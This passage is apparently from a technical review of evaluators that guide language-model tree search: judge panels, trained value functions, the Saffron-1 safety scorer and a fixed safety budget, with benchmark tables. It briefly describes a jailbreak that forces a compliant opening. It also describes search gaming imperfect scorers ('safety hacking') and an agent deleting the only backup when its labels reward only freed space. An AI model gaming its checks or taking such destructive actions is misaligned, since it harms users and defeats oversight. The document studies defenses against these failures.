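The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. People disagreed on some of the pairs too, so not every "error" was a clear mistake. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes when it compared chatbot answers.

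Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with stronger judges. The median verdict of three or four models did not clearly beat the best of those models on any of seven graded tasks. The median of three language models also repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by the specialized model Jev.

These results concern majority votes and medians. For harm, a program could instead drop a step if any evaluator rejects it. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of harmful steps and wrongly reject 10% of harmless ones, and their errors of each kind have a correlation of 0.5. Under this rule, they would together miss 5.5% of harmful steps and reject 14.5% of harmless ones. A search can often tolerate the extra rejections because it usually has other candidates. But the rule doesn't help when every evaluator misses the same harm.

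Variety among proposals may also help. *RedDebate* (2025) found that groups of debating models corrected more of their unsafe answers when their first answers differed more. This finding is a correlation, and the debates did not use a search tree.

### An evaluator trained on results

Instead of prompting a model for an opinion, an engineer can train one to predict how a branch will end. This is a value function. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, had LLaMA-2 7B attempt many training problems and checked the final answers. They then trained a separate copy of the model to minimize

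sum over all steps of (v(s_t) − z_t)²

Here v(s_t) is the predicted value of the branch after step t, and z_t is a target based on the final result. In the simplest version, every step of an attempt gets the same target, such as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The researchers then ran the same breadth-first search with different evaluators. The scores are of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful.

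| Proposer | Evaluator | School mathematics | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-2 7B with a rating prompt | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 with a rating prompt | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned | Trained value function | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with a rating prompt | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained value function | 74.0% | 19.1% |

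Without any search, the fine-tuned LLaMA model solved 41.4% of the mathematics problems and 12.7% of the games. Searching with LLaMA's prompted ratings was therefore worse than not searching. The value function did far better, even though it started from the same weights as the proposer. It had also been trained on outside information about which attempts worked. An evaluator can start from the same model as the proposer and still correct their shared errors if its training labels expose them.

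The benefit was much smaller when GPT-3.5 proposed the steps, perhaps because the value function was trained on LLaMA's attempts. Tree search also had little advantage in school mathematics. Sampling whole answers and weighting the votes with a trained reward model solved 52.3% of the problems, using about as many tokens as tree search.

A process reward model rates individual steps. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), developers usually build one by adding an output layer to a language model other than the proposer and training it on steps labeled good or bad. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search with such a scorer took more compute than best-of-N and did no better, and that the scores became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided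 Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) addresses similar errors by treating each score as uncertain and allowing for plausible mistakes in it.

The main safety problem is that the labels may leave out harm. If the training data for the agent that has to free up space on a server records only how much space each attempt freed, deleting the folder with the only backup gets a high target, and the value function learns to rate that step highly. A general model with a vague prompt might mark the step down without being told to.

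A scorer that starts from a safety-trained model might keep some of that model's tendency to avoid harm, but training it on success doesn't teach it to reflect that tendency in its scores. Feng and colleagues didn't test this. An engineer could do so with *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward models on mathematics and safety separately.

The method can also score qualities other than correctness. Feng and colleagues used it with a small GPT-2 model and a reward for following human preferences, and their best search raised the average reward from 0.32 to 2.22. A value function trained on harm labels would learn about harm, as STAIR's reward model did from a chat model's own safety ratings. Collecting such labels takes the most resources. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that self-evaluation reduces the need for outside data and for maintaining a separate model.

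### A safety scorer from outside

*Saffron-1* uses a scorer trained only for safety. An ordinary scorer rates a single continuation per call, which is why tree search needed so many calls in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. Their replacement reads the text so far, s, and returns a whole list of scores, M(s), with one entry for each possible next token a:

M(s)_a ≈ R(sa)

R(sa) is the score the ordinary safety model would give the text s after adding token a. Comparing ten tokens takes one call instead of ten.

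To train it, Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety model from Meta, to produce 4 million scores for unfinished conversations. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict the score of whichever token came next. The search never picks tokens that were missing from the training data, because their predicted scores would be arbitrary.

Llama 3 8B again wrote the answers under the attack that forces a compliant opening. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful requests when every defense had the same computing budget.

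| Defense | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion arithmetic operations to bring the attack's success rate down to about 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. Even when the search kept 64 candidates at a time, the attack still succeeded 33.6% of the time on HEx-PHI. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the experiment shows whether a model can quickly recover from a bad opening, but not how well the scorer tracks harm through a long plan. A proposer that uses a different tokenizer would also need its own version of the scorer.

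The ratings no longer depend on Llama 3's tendency to refuse, which the attack had overcome. But the new scorer imitates Llama Guard, so it will tend to repeat Llama Guard's mistakes, which can be common. In *SafeSearch* (2025), the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 matched human labels on 78.1% of 192 responses to harmful requests.

### A safety budget that success can't buy back

Adding a harm penalty to a success score lets a sufficiently promising branch outweigh its harm. The fixed budget that Ji and colleagues give each answer keeps the two apart. It starts at d, and the program tracks what remains, z:

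z_0 = d

z_{t+1} = (z_t − C_t) / γ

C_t is the safety cost of the token added at step t, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If γ is treated as 1, each step simply subtracts its cost from the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, costs of 4, 0, 3 and 5 leave 6, 6, 3 and then −2.

The state includes the remaining budget, z, alongside the text, so the search can distinguish a branch that has room for another small risk from one that has used up its budget. While z is positive, the program compares branches by how well they do the task. Once z reaches zero or below, the branch receives an infinite penalty (in practice, a very large number) that no amount of task success can offset.

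The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing tokens. If the best policy under these costs has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is because any positive chance of going over budget, multiplied by an infinite cost, would make the expected cost infinite.

A real program only approximates this policy. It samples a limited number of continuations and keeps the best, and sometimes none of them is safe. The theory also requires that costs never be negative, because otherwise later text could increase the remaining budget. Many methods had negative average costs in the experiments, so the cost model's raw scores don't meet this condition unless the program sets negative scores to zero.

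The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only what the cost function measures. If the function assigns no cost to deleting the only backup, the search can delete it without using any of the budget, and the theorem still holds. The safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues describe also remains possible, because the search still uses the success score to choose among branches that wrongly pass.

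Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver 7B, which had been safety-trained. The safety rate is the share of answers that stayed within budget.

| Model | Safety rate without search | Safety rate with budget | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 29.47% | 91.04% | 1.1 s → 71 s |
| Beaver 7B | 75.89% | 100% | 1.2 s → 39 s |

The same cost model guided the search and measured the result, so the 100% means that it scored every answer within budget. A person might have judged some to be over it. Beaver and the cost model also come from the same research project, so they could share blind spots. Still, the safety-trained proposer reached a higher rate in about half the time. Safety training in the proposer was probably useful even with an outside scorer, because it gives the search better candidates.

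The fixed limit on safety cost also kept more answers within budget than a weighted penalty did. When the program chose among 200 complete answers from Beaver, 97.8% of the chosen answers stayed within budget under the limit, compared with 85.8% under the penalty. With 500 answers from Alpaca, the figures were 65.7% and 52.2%. This measure favors the limit, which is designed to keep answers within budget. On Alpaca, the penalty gave a lower average safety cost.

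The best results used an extra network of about 0.7 billion parameters, which takes the proposer's internal state as input and predicts whether the budget will last until the end of the answer. It raised Alpaca's safety rate from 88.1% to 91.0%. The network is a value function for safety that draws on whatever the proposer's weights already represent about the text.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Source of the rating | Errors shared with the proposer | Self-preference | Safety training behind the rating |
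|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer itself | Likely, especially for missing knowledge | Possible | The proposer's own, if the prompt brings it out |
| Another general model | Fewer if its answers differ, but many remain | Mostly gone | The other model's, which may be stricter or looser |
| Several general models | Somewhat fewer, since nine judges were worth about two | Diluted if the proposer is on the panel | A mixture that depends on the voting rule |
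| Value function trained on success | Fewer where the labels expose them | Untested, but training rewards accuracy | None from the labels |
| Safety reward model | Depends on the model that supplied its scores | Untested, but it rates no text of its own | The safety model's, with its mistakes |
| Safety budget | Same as for the scorer that sets the costs | Same as for that scorer | Same as for that scorer |

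Unlike the other rows, the budget is a rule for using scores, which any of the other evaluators could supply. An engineer could keep same-model self-evaluation, prompt the model separately to score harm, and apply a fixed limit to the harm score. A high success score then couldn't outweigh harm the model identified, but the limit wouldn't catch harm the model missed.

A different evaluator is most attractive when the proposer's errors are the main worry and a comparably capable model is available. A much weaker model may not be capable enough to identify the consequences of a difficult plan. Replacing self-evaluation with a value function trained on correct answers could make a search more capable but less safe, because that function may be the best evaluator for predicting success and still be the worst at detecting harm.

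A value function can rank the branches while a separate general model or safety model rules out harmful ones. The extra ratings add time and expense, but the program can reduce both by checking for harm only in the few branches it is about to keep, or in any action it is about to carry out.
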